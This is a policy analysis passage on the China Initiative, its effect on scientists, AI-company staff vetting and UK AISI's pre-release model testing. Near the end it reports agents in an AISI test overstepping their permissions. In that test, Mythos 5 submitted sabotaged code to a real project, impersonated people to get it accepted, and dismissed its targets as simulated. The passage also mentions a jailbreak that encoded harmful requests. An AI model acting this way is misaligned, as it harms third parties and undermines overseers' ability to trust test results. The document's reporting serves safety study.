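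Few of the academic cases concerned theft. To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the person took a trade secret and meant to benefit a foreign government. University scientists publish most of their work, so there is often no secret to take. Prosecutors can far more easily show that a professor left a Chinese post off a federal grant application. Agencies ask about foreign posts and money to spot conflicts of interest and avoid paying twice for the same work. A deliberate omission can amount to fraud or a false statement.

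The Justice Department never published a complete list of China Initiative cases or defined what counted as one, so the best public database comes from the magazine MIT Technology Review. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) cites the magazine's total of 77 cases and 162 defendants. When the magazine published its analysis in December 2021, courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. That rate is hard to interpret because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where American courts could not reach them. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another count covers research integrity cases, which mostly involved undisclosed ties. There were 23 of these, and they made up about half of the new cases in 2020. Six of the 23 had ended in guilty pleas, eight had ended in dismissal or acquittal,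 and nine were still open.

Other counts of the academic cases differ. Justice Department figures that the Los Angeles Times obtained in September 2021 showed 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, listed 24 academics and government scientists, nine of whom had been acquitted or had their charges dismissed. The group also noticed that the department had removed cases, including several that had failed, from its online list without explanation.

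The removed cases included those of five visiting scientists whom prosecutors had accused of concealing links to the Chinese military. One of them, Kaikai Zhao, was studying machine learning at Indiana University. The department dropped all five cases in July 2021 without giving a reason. Law360's *'Overheated'* reported that documents from the litigation revealed doubts inside the FBI about whether the scientists had broken the law.

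### The cases of Gang Chen and Charles Lieber

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and a naturalised US citizen, on 14 January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding several Chinese posts when he applied for an Energy Department grant, and of failing to declare a Chinese bank account. They also cited $19 million from a Chinese university, which MIT said had come to the institute under a formal agreement, not to Chen personally. MIT paid for his defence, and within a week nearly 200 people had signed a letter from his colleagues, according to The Wire China. His laboratory still closed, and his research group dispersed.

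The case depended on what the grant application required Chen to disclose. Energy Department officials told prosecutors that he did not have to list the posts and that they would have funded him even if he had. Thomas reported for the American Institute of Physics' policy news service that a judge dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022, after prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain them. Chen had been under indictment for a year, which prosecutors might have avoided by checking with the department before his arrest.

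Charles Lieber, who is American-born, was head of Harvard's chemistry department when agents arrested him in January 2020. He had signed a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government programme that recruits scientists working abroad. The contract promised him up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. When Defense Department investigators asked him about the programme in 2018, he denied ever being invited to join it.

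A jury convicted Lieber in December 2021 of making false statements about his ties to China, and of tax and banking offences over money he received through them. The judge sentenced him to two days in prison, which he had already served, followed by six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine. In 2025 Lieber, a leading American chemist, took up a research post in Shenzhen, China.

Prosecutors charged neither Lieber nor Chen with spying or passing on secrets. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) cites Georgetown University analyst Emily Weinstein, who argued that the department should separate cases like Lieber's from espionage cases. This would have made the public record clearer, but it wouldn't have helped Chen, who had broken no disclosure rule.

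### The end of the programme and attempts to revive it

Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. In the speech announcing this, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen 2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create "a harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct involving China or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He also said he had heard from universities that the grant cases were producing a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists.

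Olsen replaced the programme with a strategy covering several hostile states but kept the option of prosecuting academics. His division would supervise those cases and ask whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered to the agency, and whether the case affected national or economic security. Voluntarily correcting an earlier omission would count against prosecution. Chen's case would probably have failed to meet these criteria at the start.

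Existing cases continued, sometimes for years. In April 2022 a jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, on four counts. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the fourth in July 2024, almost five years after his arrest.

Republicans in the House of Representatives have repeatedly tried to bring the programme back. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a similar "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Initiative", but the Senate did not pass it. House appropriators also tried to use the department's annual funding to restart the programme, but negotiators left this out of the final agreements in March 2024 and January 2026. Prosecutors can bring the same charges without a named programme. In 2025 they charged several Chinese researchers connected with the University of Michigan over smuggled biological materials.

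### Thefts and concealment that did happen

Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the Science journals, went too far when he wrote that the programme had found very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had reached China prematurely. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital's research institute in Ohio, admitted stealing trade secrets about isolating exosomes, tiny particles that doctors can use to diagnose disease. They had set up a company in China to sell the technology. A jury also convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal designs for aircraft engines.

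Some disclosure failures were serious too. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, went to prison after admitting that he lied to hide Chinese funding while using about $4 million in American research grants. An agency has good reason to want to know whether a grant holder also owes work to a foreign employer, even if nobody steals anything. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) still ranks insiders as the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage and names the Thousand Talents Plan among the recruitment schemes behind it.

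Defenders also argue that charging many people of Chinese descent does not prove bias if China does much of the spying. The Cardozo Law Review article *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* examined economic espionage cases from before the programme. It found differences in outcomes suggesting that prosecutors charged innocent Asian defendants more often than innocent defendants of other races, but it could not rule out that offences by Chinese Americans had really risen.

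These cases justify investigating theft, but they only weakly support using grant forms to find it. The clearest thefts involved commercial secrets with an obvious buyer, while many of the failed cases against academics were about what a professor should have written on a form.

### Departures from the United States

Critics most often quote the finding that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 per cent after the programme began. Xie, Lin and colleagues circulated an early version of the study, *Caught in the Crossfire*, in 2022, and PNAS published it in 2023. They searched a large database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later moved to one abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the published version, gives a total of 19,955 such people between 2010 and 2021. The annual number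 rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share who went to China rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

The departure count has no comparison group, so the 75 per cent increase includes growth that would have happened anyway. If the figure compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by about 20 per cent a year after the programme began, up from about 7 per cent a year before it. At the earlier rate, they would have risen by about 21 per cent over those three years instead of 75. The acceleration is still substantial, though Xie and colleagues describe the number who returned to China as very small compared with the number who stayed.

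The same team surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, most of them citing fear of legal liability for a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to want to avoid grants.

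These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The researchers had no national list to sample at random from, and they ran the survey on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest. They warn that self-selection and social desirability bias would both tend to exaggerate the programme's effect. The subject was also constantly in the news during the survey, which coincided with Lieber's conviction, the dismissal of Chen's case and the end of the programme.

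An earlier survey that Flynn and colleagues cite does include a comparison group. In 2021, 50.7 per cent of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, against 11.7 per cent of other scientists. It seems safe to conclude that fear was widespread, though the exact share is uncertain.

### Research output in the United States

Scientists' output fell much less than one might expect from their fear. Flynn and colleagues compared 29,587 US-based scientists with Chinese names to 129,032 other US-based scientists, matched on measures such as earlier publications, career length and foreign co-authors. After 2016, the scientists with Chinese names published about 2 per cent fewer papers than the matched group. The fall was about 6 per cent when counting only American journals and giving more weight to the most cited ones.

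They were also 7 per cent more likely to stop publishing, which the paper converts into a loss of 1,286 researchers. This estimate may be unreliable, because the coefficient and standard error printed beside it are the same as those for a different group, researchers based in China, and would not make the result statistically significant.

The losses were largest in biomedicine and health. In engineering and computing, the fields closest to AI, ethnically Chinese researchers published more than their matched colleagues. The sample was too small to examine AI separately.

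An inquiry by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, probably explains part of this pattern. In August 2018 the NIH director asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the inquiry had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about nine in ten cases involved China. Some of these scientists lost their grants or jobs, but few faced criminal charges. *Pandora's Box* quotes a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledging that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers.

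*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the inquiry's effect by tracking 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group published about 2 per cent fewer biomedical papers than the second, and citations to their papers fell by about 10 per cent. In interviews, scientists described losing NIH money, having fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and becoming reluctant to start projects with China.

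Some of the 10 per cent may not be a loss of quality. Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China began citing American papers less after 2016, which would probably have hurt scientists with Chinese collaborators most, however good their work was.

### Researchers in China who had American co-authors

The programme also affected researchers in China, whom the Justice Department could not easily prosecute. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had depended heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had depended on Europeans. After 2018 the first group received 3.9 fewer citations a year than they otherwise would have, a fall of 6 per cent from an average of 63.6. They also published about 9 per cent fewer papers in the most cited journals. They found new co-authors outside the United States, but these had weaker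 publication records.

An earlier version of the paper, *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024), gives the fall in citations as 13 per cent in its abstract and introduction, but as about 6 per cent in its results section. Both versions have the same table, which shows a loss of 3.9 citations against an average of 63.6, or about 6 per cent. The lower figure is therefore the one to use, and 13 per cent looks like an error in the summary.

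A larger but less noticed difference between the versions is the estimated loss of papers in top journals across all Chinese science, which rose from about 6 per cent in 2024 to about 20 per cent in 2025. Both versions extrapolate from the sample by assuming that other Chinese researchers suffered in the same proportion as those who depended most on Americans, so neither estimate deserves much weight.

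The 6 per cent estimate assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the programme, but their citations had already begun to diverge before 2018 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.006). The result for top journals passed the same check for earlier divergence and is more reliable.

The weakening of Chinese research, which a supporter of the programme might welcome, came mainly from the end of joint work, most of it intended for open publication. American scientists lost their partners too, and studies disagree on how much this hurt them. Aghion and colleagues found no apparent effect on US researchers who had worked with China, while Jia and colleagues found a clear one in the life sciences.

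### How far the studies isolate the programme's effect

| Study | Scientists followed | Comparison group | Last year of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues, departures | People with Chinese surnames who left the US | None | 2021 |
| Flynn and colleagues, output | US-based scientists with Chinese names | Matched US-based scientists with other names | 2019 |
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with co-authors in China | US life scientists with co-authors in other countries | 2021 |
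| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with US co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | 2021 |

Surnames are a rough guide to ancestry and a very poor guide to citizenship. A search for Chinese names picks up a third-generation Californian and a Singaporean along with a student from Beijing. Including people who had little to fear probably makes the measured effect on output too small. The measured effect on departures could be too large, because many Chinese scientists share a name, and a database that merges a Wei Wang in Michigan with another in Nanjing can record a move that never happened. The study of NIH investigations largely avoids this problem by grouping scientists by their past co-authors.

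The pandemic makes the departure figures much harder to interpret, because it disrupted travel and hiring in 2020 and 2021 and coincided with a rise in anti-Asian hostility. Almost as many survey respondents attributed feeling unsafe to anti-Asian hate and violence (65 per cent) as to government investigations (67 per cent). But the pandemic cannot explain the 2 to 6 per cent fall in output, because those data end in 2019. The decline among life scientists with Chinese co-authors also began in 2019.

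Chinese universities offered money, laboratories and prestige throughout this period, and returns to China were already rising steadily well before 2018. The best evidence that this pull was not the whole explanation is a study of students by Flynn and colleagues, which used public CVs to show that ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States after 2016. Those who stayed away became more likely to choose another English-speaking country, which the pull of Chinese universities would not explain, and the researchers found no matching rise in enrolment in China.

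None of the studies separates the effect of the prosecutions from the effects of other events. Flynn and colleagues date the change from 2016, two years before the programme existed, and attribute it to political tension in general. Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" as a label for all the restrictions of 2018, including the NIH inquiry. Together the studies provide good evidence that American suspicion of Chinese ties led to the loss of some research and some researchers. They can't show how much of that loss would have been avoided if the Justice Department had not charged any professors.

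### Applying the findings to AI safety research

No comparable study of AI safety researchers appears to exist, and the figures above don't transfer easily to them because output rose in computing but fell in medicine. Many safety researchers work at companies and publish only part of what they do, so a count of papers would miss much of any change. The field is also small, so a 2 per cent fall in its output would be too slight to detect.

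The fear of making an honest mistake on a form is more likely to carry over to security screening, because the Energy Department's questionnaire and the clearance form both require long, detailed answers. Someone who avoids federal grants for this reason has the same reason to avoid a national laboratory's supercomputer or a job that needs a clearance.

As in the Wen Ho Lee case, the effects can also reach people whom a screen exempts. Chen was a citizen, and ethnically Chinese students who had not come from China also became less likely to pursue American doctorates. Counting only foreign nationals would therefore probably underestimate how many safety researchers a nationality rule would affect. Company work differs because a model's weights are a real trade secret. Investigators at an AI developer would more often be looking for an actual theft, as in the exosome case, and would have less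 excuse for relying on paperwork.

Any effect of the June 2026 order would take time to appear. Junming Huang, who co-wrote the departures study, said in Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* that attitudes took a year to change after the China Initiative began, and that recovery would take longer. A useful study of safety researchers would need to start soon and track job moves, grant applications and refused offers as well as papers. It would also need a comparison group, perhaps safety researchers of Chinese descent in Britain or Canada, whom the American rules affect less directly.

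## How AI companies vet staff and outside researchers

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how closely to vet the people who work on their models. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up security vetting of staff and recruits because they feared Chinese espionage. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise any access to its model weights. The companies disclose much less about how they choose those people, so the best guides are export-control practice and a few published proposals.

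### Writing a technology control plan

A technology control plan sets out in writing who may access an employer's controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six parts in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At an AI developer, a senior executive would be responsible for the plan, and staff would learn that a model's output can itself be controlled technology. Self-evaluation could mean checking every few months whether people who have changed jobs still have their old permissions.

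An employer applying for a licence for a foreign researcher must include the plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require the plan to explain how the employer will keep the technology from foreign persons the licence doesn't cover. After approval, the employer normally reports once a year on the researcher's visa and job, and the researcher signs a promise not to pass the technology on. At the University of Pittsburgh, a full plan also gives each participant's nationality and covers security after the project ends. Security after the project matters for model testing because the dangerous answers a tester collected remain on file after the test.

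Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security that every frontier developer whose foreign staff might see controlled information should have such a plan. They propose three tiers of vetting but say little about what should follow a refusal, so a company would have to design that part itself.

A Canadian engineer who uses the released model to write code would be in the lightest tier. The company checks the engineer's name against government lists of restricted people, and checks the engineer's legal status if the job involves controlled technology. If the name matches, the company first compares birth dates and addresses, because many people share names. A true match could make it illegal to give the engineer controlled technology. Canadian citizenship would at most block access to particular files until the company got a licence. Ordinary account records are probably enough logging, since customers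 can use the same model.

A Chinese citizen who tests unreleased models would be in the middle tier. In that tier, the company reviews the researcher's travel, foreign contacts and sources of income, and logs every prompt and response. If a model produces a controlled method for growing a pathogen, the company can use the log to identify who saw it and to report the release to the government. Because the log would also contain the method, the company has to restrict access to the log as carefully as access to the test.

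A refusal at this level could be partial, barring the tester from weapons-related tests but still allowing work on deception. A tester refused because of a paid post at a Chinese university could resign from the post and ask for a new review.

An engineer who can copy the weights or train a helpful-only version would be in the strictest tier. The company would adapt the government's clearance guidelines, SEAD-4, and use a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks. It would record every copy of the weights and every change to the safeguards, with the name of a second employee who approved each one. A researcher who failed this review might still study the model's internals through tools that run an analysis without letting anyone copy the weights. The work would be slower, and a colleague would have to do any step that required moving the weights.

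Someone who fails a company's own review generally has no right to the written reasons or hearing available in a clearance case. A fair plan would therefore let someone outside the security team reconsider a refusal.

### Judging contacts instead of passports

The middle tier's "substantive contacts" review is taken from section 126.18 of the State Department's arms-export rules (ITAR). The section applies to foreign organisations that lawfully hold American military technology and employ people of several nationalities. Under eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, such an employer can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it has employees sign a confidentiality agreement and screens them for ties to restricted countries. These ties include travel, business, continuing contact with the country's nationals,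 a home or salary there, and "continued demonstrated allegiance".

The employer must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request. Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone. But an employee's substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, are presumed to create a risk that the technology will be diverted, and only the State Department can decide otherwise.

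This test can catch people whom a passport check would miss. An Irish engineer would have to explain a consulting contract in Shenzhen, while a Chinese-born Canadian with no remaining ties to China could pass. However, a Canadian who phones their parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and so does a safety researcher who writes papers with colleagues in Beijing. Read literally, the test presumes that both are a risk. A company that copied it would need to let its reviewers set that presumption aside, or the review would exclude many of the same people as a nationality rule.

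The rule itself also still uses nationality. A separate exemption covers employees who are nationals only of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, and requires no review of their contacts. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) introduced the contacts test for organisations that can't use that exemption because of their own country's laws.

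Section 126.18 permits only transfers that take place abroad, so an American AI company can use it only as a template. A Chinese tester in California who passed a review of their contacts would still face the State Department's policy of denial.

### A stricter standard for stopping foreign intelligence services

Khawam and Schnabel cite the SL5 Task Force as proposing something similar, but the task force's standard is much more demanding. The task force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. "SL5" means security strong enough that it might stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable intelligence services. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the draft binds neither company. The group wants developers to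 be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at all five complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire but checked against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. The Canadian engineer who needed a list check under Khawam and Schnabel's plan would therefore have to fill in a long personal history. The company also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and agreements become stricter at each higher level.

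| Sensitivity level | What the employee agrees to |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Also special rules for people in charge of weights, and restrictions after leaving |

California law voids most non-compete agreements, so the restrictions after leaving would probably have to concern secrecy rather than where the person works next.

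The draft's rules on rooms and computers would affect safety researchers at least as much as the questionnaire. Every terminal connected to the protected network would be in a secure area. Only people at level 5 could enter without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. Research on a model's internals would take place inside an even more isolated system, where the draft prohibits interactive coding and requires the company to test and sign all code before it runs. Researchers often look at one result, change a line of code and try again within seconds. Under these rules, a morning's work could take weeks, even for an American with a clean record.

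Thiergart and colleagues' draft does not settle how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, which is the hardest question for a workforce with so many foreign researchers. An American investigator can readily confirm ten years of jobs and addresses in Ohio but may be unable to do so in Beijing, and a company could refuse an applicant because it could not get the records. The draft also does not settle how far a company may monitor staff in states with strict privacy laws, including California.

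The draft describes private vetting as "inherently limited" and suggests that companies may need the government's help. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher go further, arguing that Washington should be responsible for the security of frontier developers rather than treating it as "a private business decision". Khawam and Schnabel want the government to support vetting that the companies run themselves.

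Government vetting makes sense if the threat is a foreign intelligence service, because companies cannot search intelligence files. But governments usually vet people for sensitive work through security clearances, which almost all foreign nationals are barred from holding. A government that took over company vetting could easily apply the same rule, and safety teams would then lose their foreign members, even those who had done well in the company's own review.

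### What employment law forbids

The federal Immigration and Nationality Act (8 U.S.C. § 1324b) bars employers with at least four staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. This ban protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, but not researchers on work visas. Some courts let visa holders sue private employers for such discrimination under an older civil-rights statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1981.

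An employer may require citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that export rules contain no hiring requirements. A developer therefore can't use export-controlled code as a reason to advertise a safety job as "US citizens only."

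Companies have broken the law while trying to comply with export rules. General Motors combined its export check with the check that every new employee is allowed to work in the United States. As a result, it made green-card holders show a foreign passport before starting work, though the law let them choose which documents to present. The company agreed to pay $365,000 in penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Settles Immigration-Based Discrimination Claims for $365,000* (2023).

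The department advises employers to keep the two checks separate and to ask about export status only when a job requires access to controlled items. Khawam and Schnabel's lightest tier does not fit this advice well, because it includes a status check for most employees. A developer could reply that anyone using a powerful internal model might receive an answer containing controlled information, which is a reasonable argument for checking testers but a weak one for checking accountants.

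Separate civil-rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, and it protects citizens as well as foreigners. A company that required a contacts review only for staff with Chinese names would risk a lawsuit. Asking everyone in a tier the same questions, including Americans, would lower that risk.

In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act adds rules for companies that hire an outside firm to report on someone's character or way of life. The company must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Federal law also requires the employer to provide the report before refusing someone a job because of it.

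Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. According to Just Security, he said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". His objection is reasonable where a report would reveal an informant or a surveillance method. But many foreign-influence checks rely on public papers, patents and company records, and an investigator can easily confuse two researchers who share a common Chinese name. The candidate is often best placed to notice the mistake.

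Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress could override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and keep them for all others. A more careful version might let a company withhold the secret parts of a report but still require it to disclose the facts it relied on.

### The government's offer to help with vetting

In June 2026, President Trump's memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, directed the Departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October to protect the most advanced AI technology. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things these partnerships "may include", along with shared threat intelligence and joint exercises in attacking AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline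 Procurement* (2026) confirms that taking part is voluntary.

The agencies could therefore meet the deadline without vetting anyone. They do not appear to have announced a vetting service since then, though they might have made private arrangements with individual companies.

Khawam and Schnabel hope for a scheme in which a developer would submit an employee's name and government officers would check it against intelligence files. The officers would keep the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation on access. A favourable recommendation could help a foreign researcher a great deal by giving a nervous employer a reason to keep them on the project.

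A researcher could find an unfavourable recommendation almost impossible to contest. The company wouldn't know the reason for it, so it couldn't explain the decision or judge whether the officers had mistaken the researcher for someone else. The memorandum states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Few companies would ignore a warning from the NSA, so an optional recommendation could have the same effect as a clearance denial, but without a hearing. The agencies could reduce this danger by giving the researcher an unclassified summary and a chance to reply, as officials do in clearance cases.

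### Programmes for outside researchers

Outside researchers usually face lighter checks than a developer's own staff and get much less access. The most basic check is location. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models only in listed countries, and China isn't on either list. Because this check depends on where researchers are rather than their citizenship, a Chinese citizen at Stanford can open an account but an American in Shanghai can't.

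In September 2025, Anthropic added a rule barring any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries, wherever the organisation operates. The rule would cut off a Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore, including its Singaporean staff, but not a Chinese citizen at a Singaporean university.

In April 2025, OpenAI also began asking some organisations to verify an identity before they could use its most advanced models through its paid API. One person submitted a government identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A passport shows its holder's nationality but a Californian driving licence doesn't, so a company can run this check without learning who is a foreign national. This helps explain why Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in June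 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given independent researchers free credit to use their models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 to applicants in supported countries for work on the responsible use of AI. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has offered credit for research on safety and alignment (making models act as people intend). The credit is useful to a student who wants to run thousands of prompts, but it covers only the standard models with their safeguards on.

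AI companies use trusted-access programmes to relax some safeguards for people they have checked. Most of the public ones have been for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only scheme. Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program two months later for professionals whose legitimate work, such as testing a client's network, would otherwise trigger the model's filters.

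The launch announcements explained how to apply but not how reviewers would weigh an applicant's citizenship, employer or foreign ties. OpenAI also didn't publish its criteria for inviting applicants to use its most permissive models. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston could meet every published condition and still not know whether nationality had counted against them. The government reportedly also helps choose partners for the most restricted models, and it hasn't published its criteria either.

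A researcher who studies deception has no obvious equivalent to apply to. Negotiating access with each developer, as METR does, is difficult for a single academic. Another possibility is a fellowship. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays researchers to work on safety projects, mentored by the company's staff, but it has required permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Fellows have also mainly used public models and models with published weights, so they don't necessarily gain access to unreleased ones.

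Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that programmes like these are a poor substitute for independent access, partly because companies choose who studies them. A company can turn down a critic without giving a reason, and an applicant who suspects they were rejected for their nationality can't prove it. The paper proposed letting independent bodies such as universities decide which researchers to trust, and protecting those researchers from losing their accounts when they test a model's safeguards in good faith. This would work well for public models, but a developer would have more reason to object if the researcher wanted a helpful-only model, because the developer would be relying on another organisation's judgement about someone who could use the model in an attack.

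## Foreign safety institutes and the screens other governments use

Until September 2026, UK AISI had closer access to unreleased American models than almost any other outside tester. Then Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, reportedly at the White House's request. The restriction applied to the whole institute, so an American working there would have lost access along with British colleagues.

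### What the institute contributed before September

Developers let UK AISI test their models voluntarily. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had access to model versions from several stages of development, configurations it never released, internal security information, and data from its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic said British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful requests by encoding them. The company redesigned its safeguards because patching that one method would have left similar ones open.

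This work continued into the summer of 2026, when UK AISI helped test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, as Quartz reported. In July the institute measured how well Claude Opus 5 could attack a simulated computer network, and Anthropic included the testing in the model's safety report.

The institute's best-documented finding came from a test of models that included Mythos 5, about seven weeks after that model's release. Staff gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July they noticed unusual data leaving their systems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations without permission. Ticong counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted sabotaged code to a real open-source project, then posed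 as other people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

UK AISI then rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why this had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A developer could therefore be wrong to dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model had written that the test wasn't real.

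### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Early coverage relied on a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to the UK's safety testing institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

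On 24 September Politico gave a different explanation. It reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates White House cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

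The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic could have withheld the model at the government's request. Its launch announcement supports this reading. Anthropic wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access, so officials apparently already had some say in who received the model.

It is still unclear when the White House made the request. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the decision to late September and places Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 after it. That order of events is impossible, because newspapers had reported the exclusion by 9 September. Officials may have made the request privately before the launch, or Anthropic may have guessed what they wanted and received a formal request later.

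A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But Britain's Cabinet Office said in early September that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. If both statements are true, either American testers had finished with Astra before the British began, or officials applied the policy less consistently than the quotation suggests.

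Only weak evidence suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish the institute for its findings about Mythos 5. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the incident, and the White House request also covered OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to resent those findings. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) mentioned the withholding and the findings together in its headline but noted that Anthropic had not linked them.

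The request may have affected more than one model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed withholding them from the institute.

### The return of access in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The newspaper reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the reversal, and that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher also cites the Guardian for the reversal, but cites only the Telegraph for the lobbying and the three companies.

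There was little official confirmation. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. The Cabinet Office's earlier statement described continuing cooperation with Anthropic but did not explain the missing test.

Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Politico and Reuters describe a request. "Request" seems the safer word, since the reports mention no legal instrument like the June letter to Anthropic. If it was a request, the reversal is also harder to rely on, because officials can repeat the request as informally as they withdrew it.

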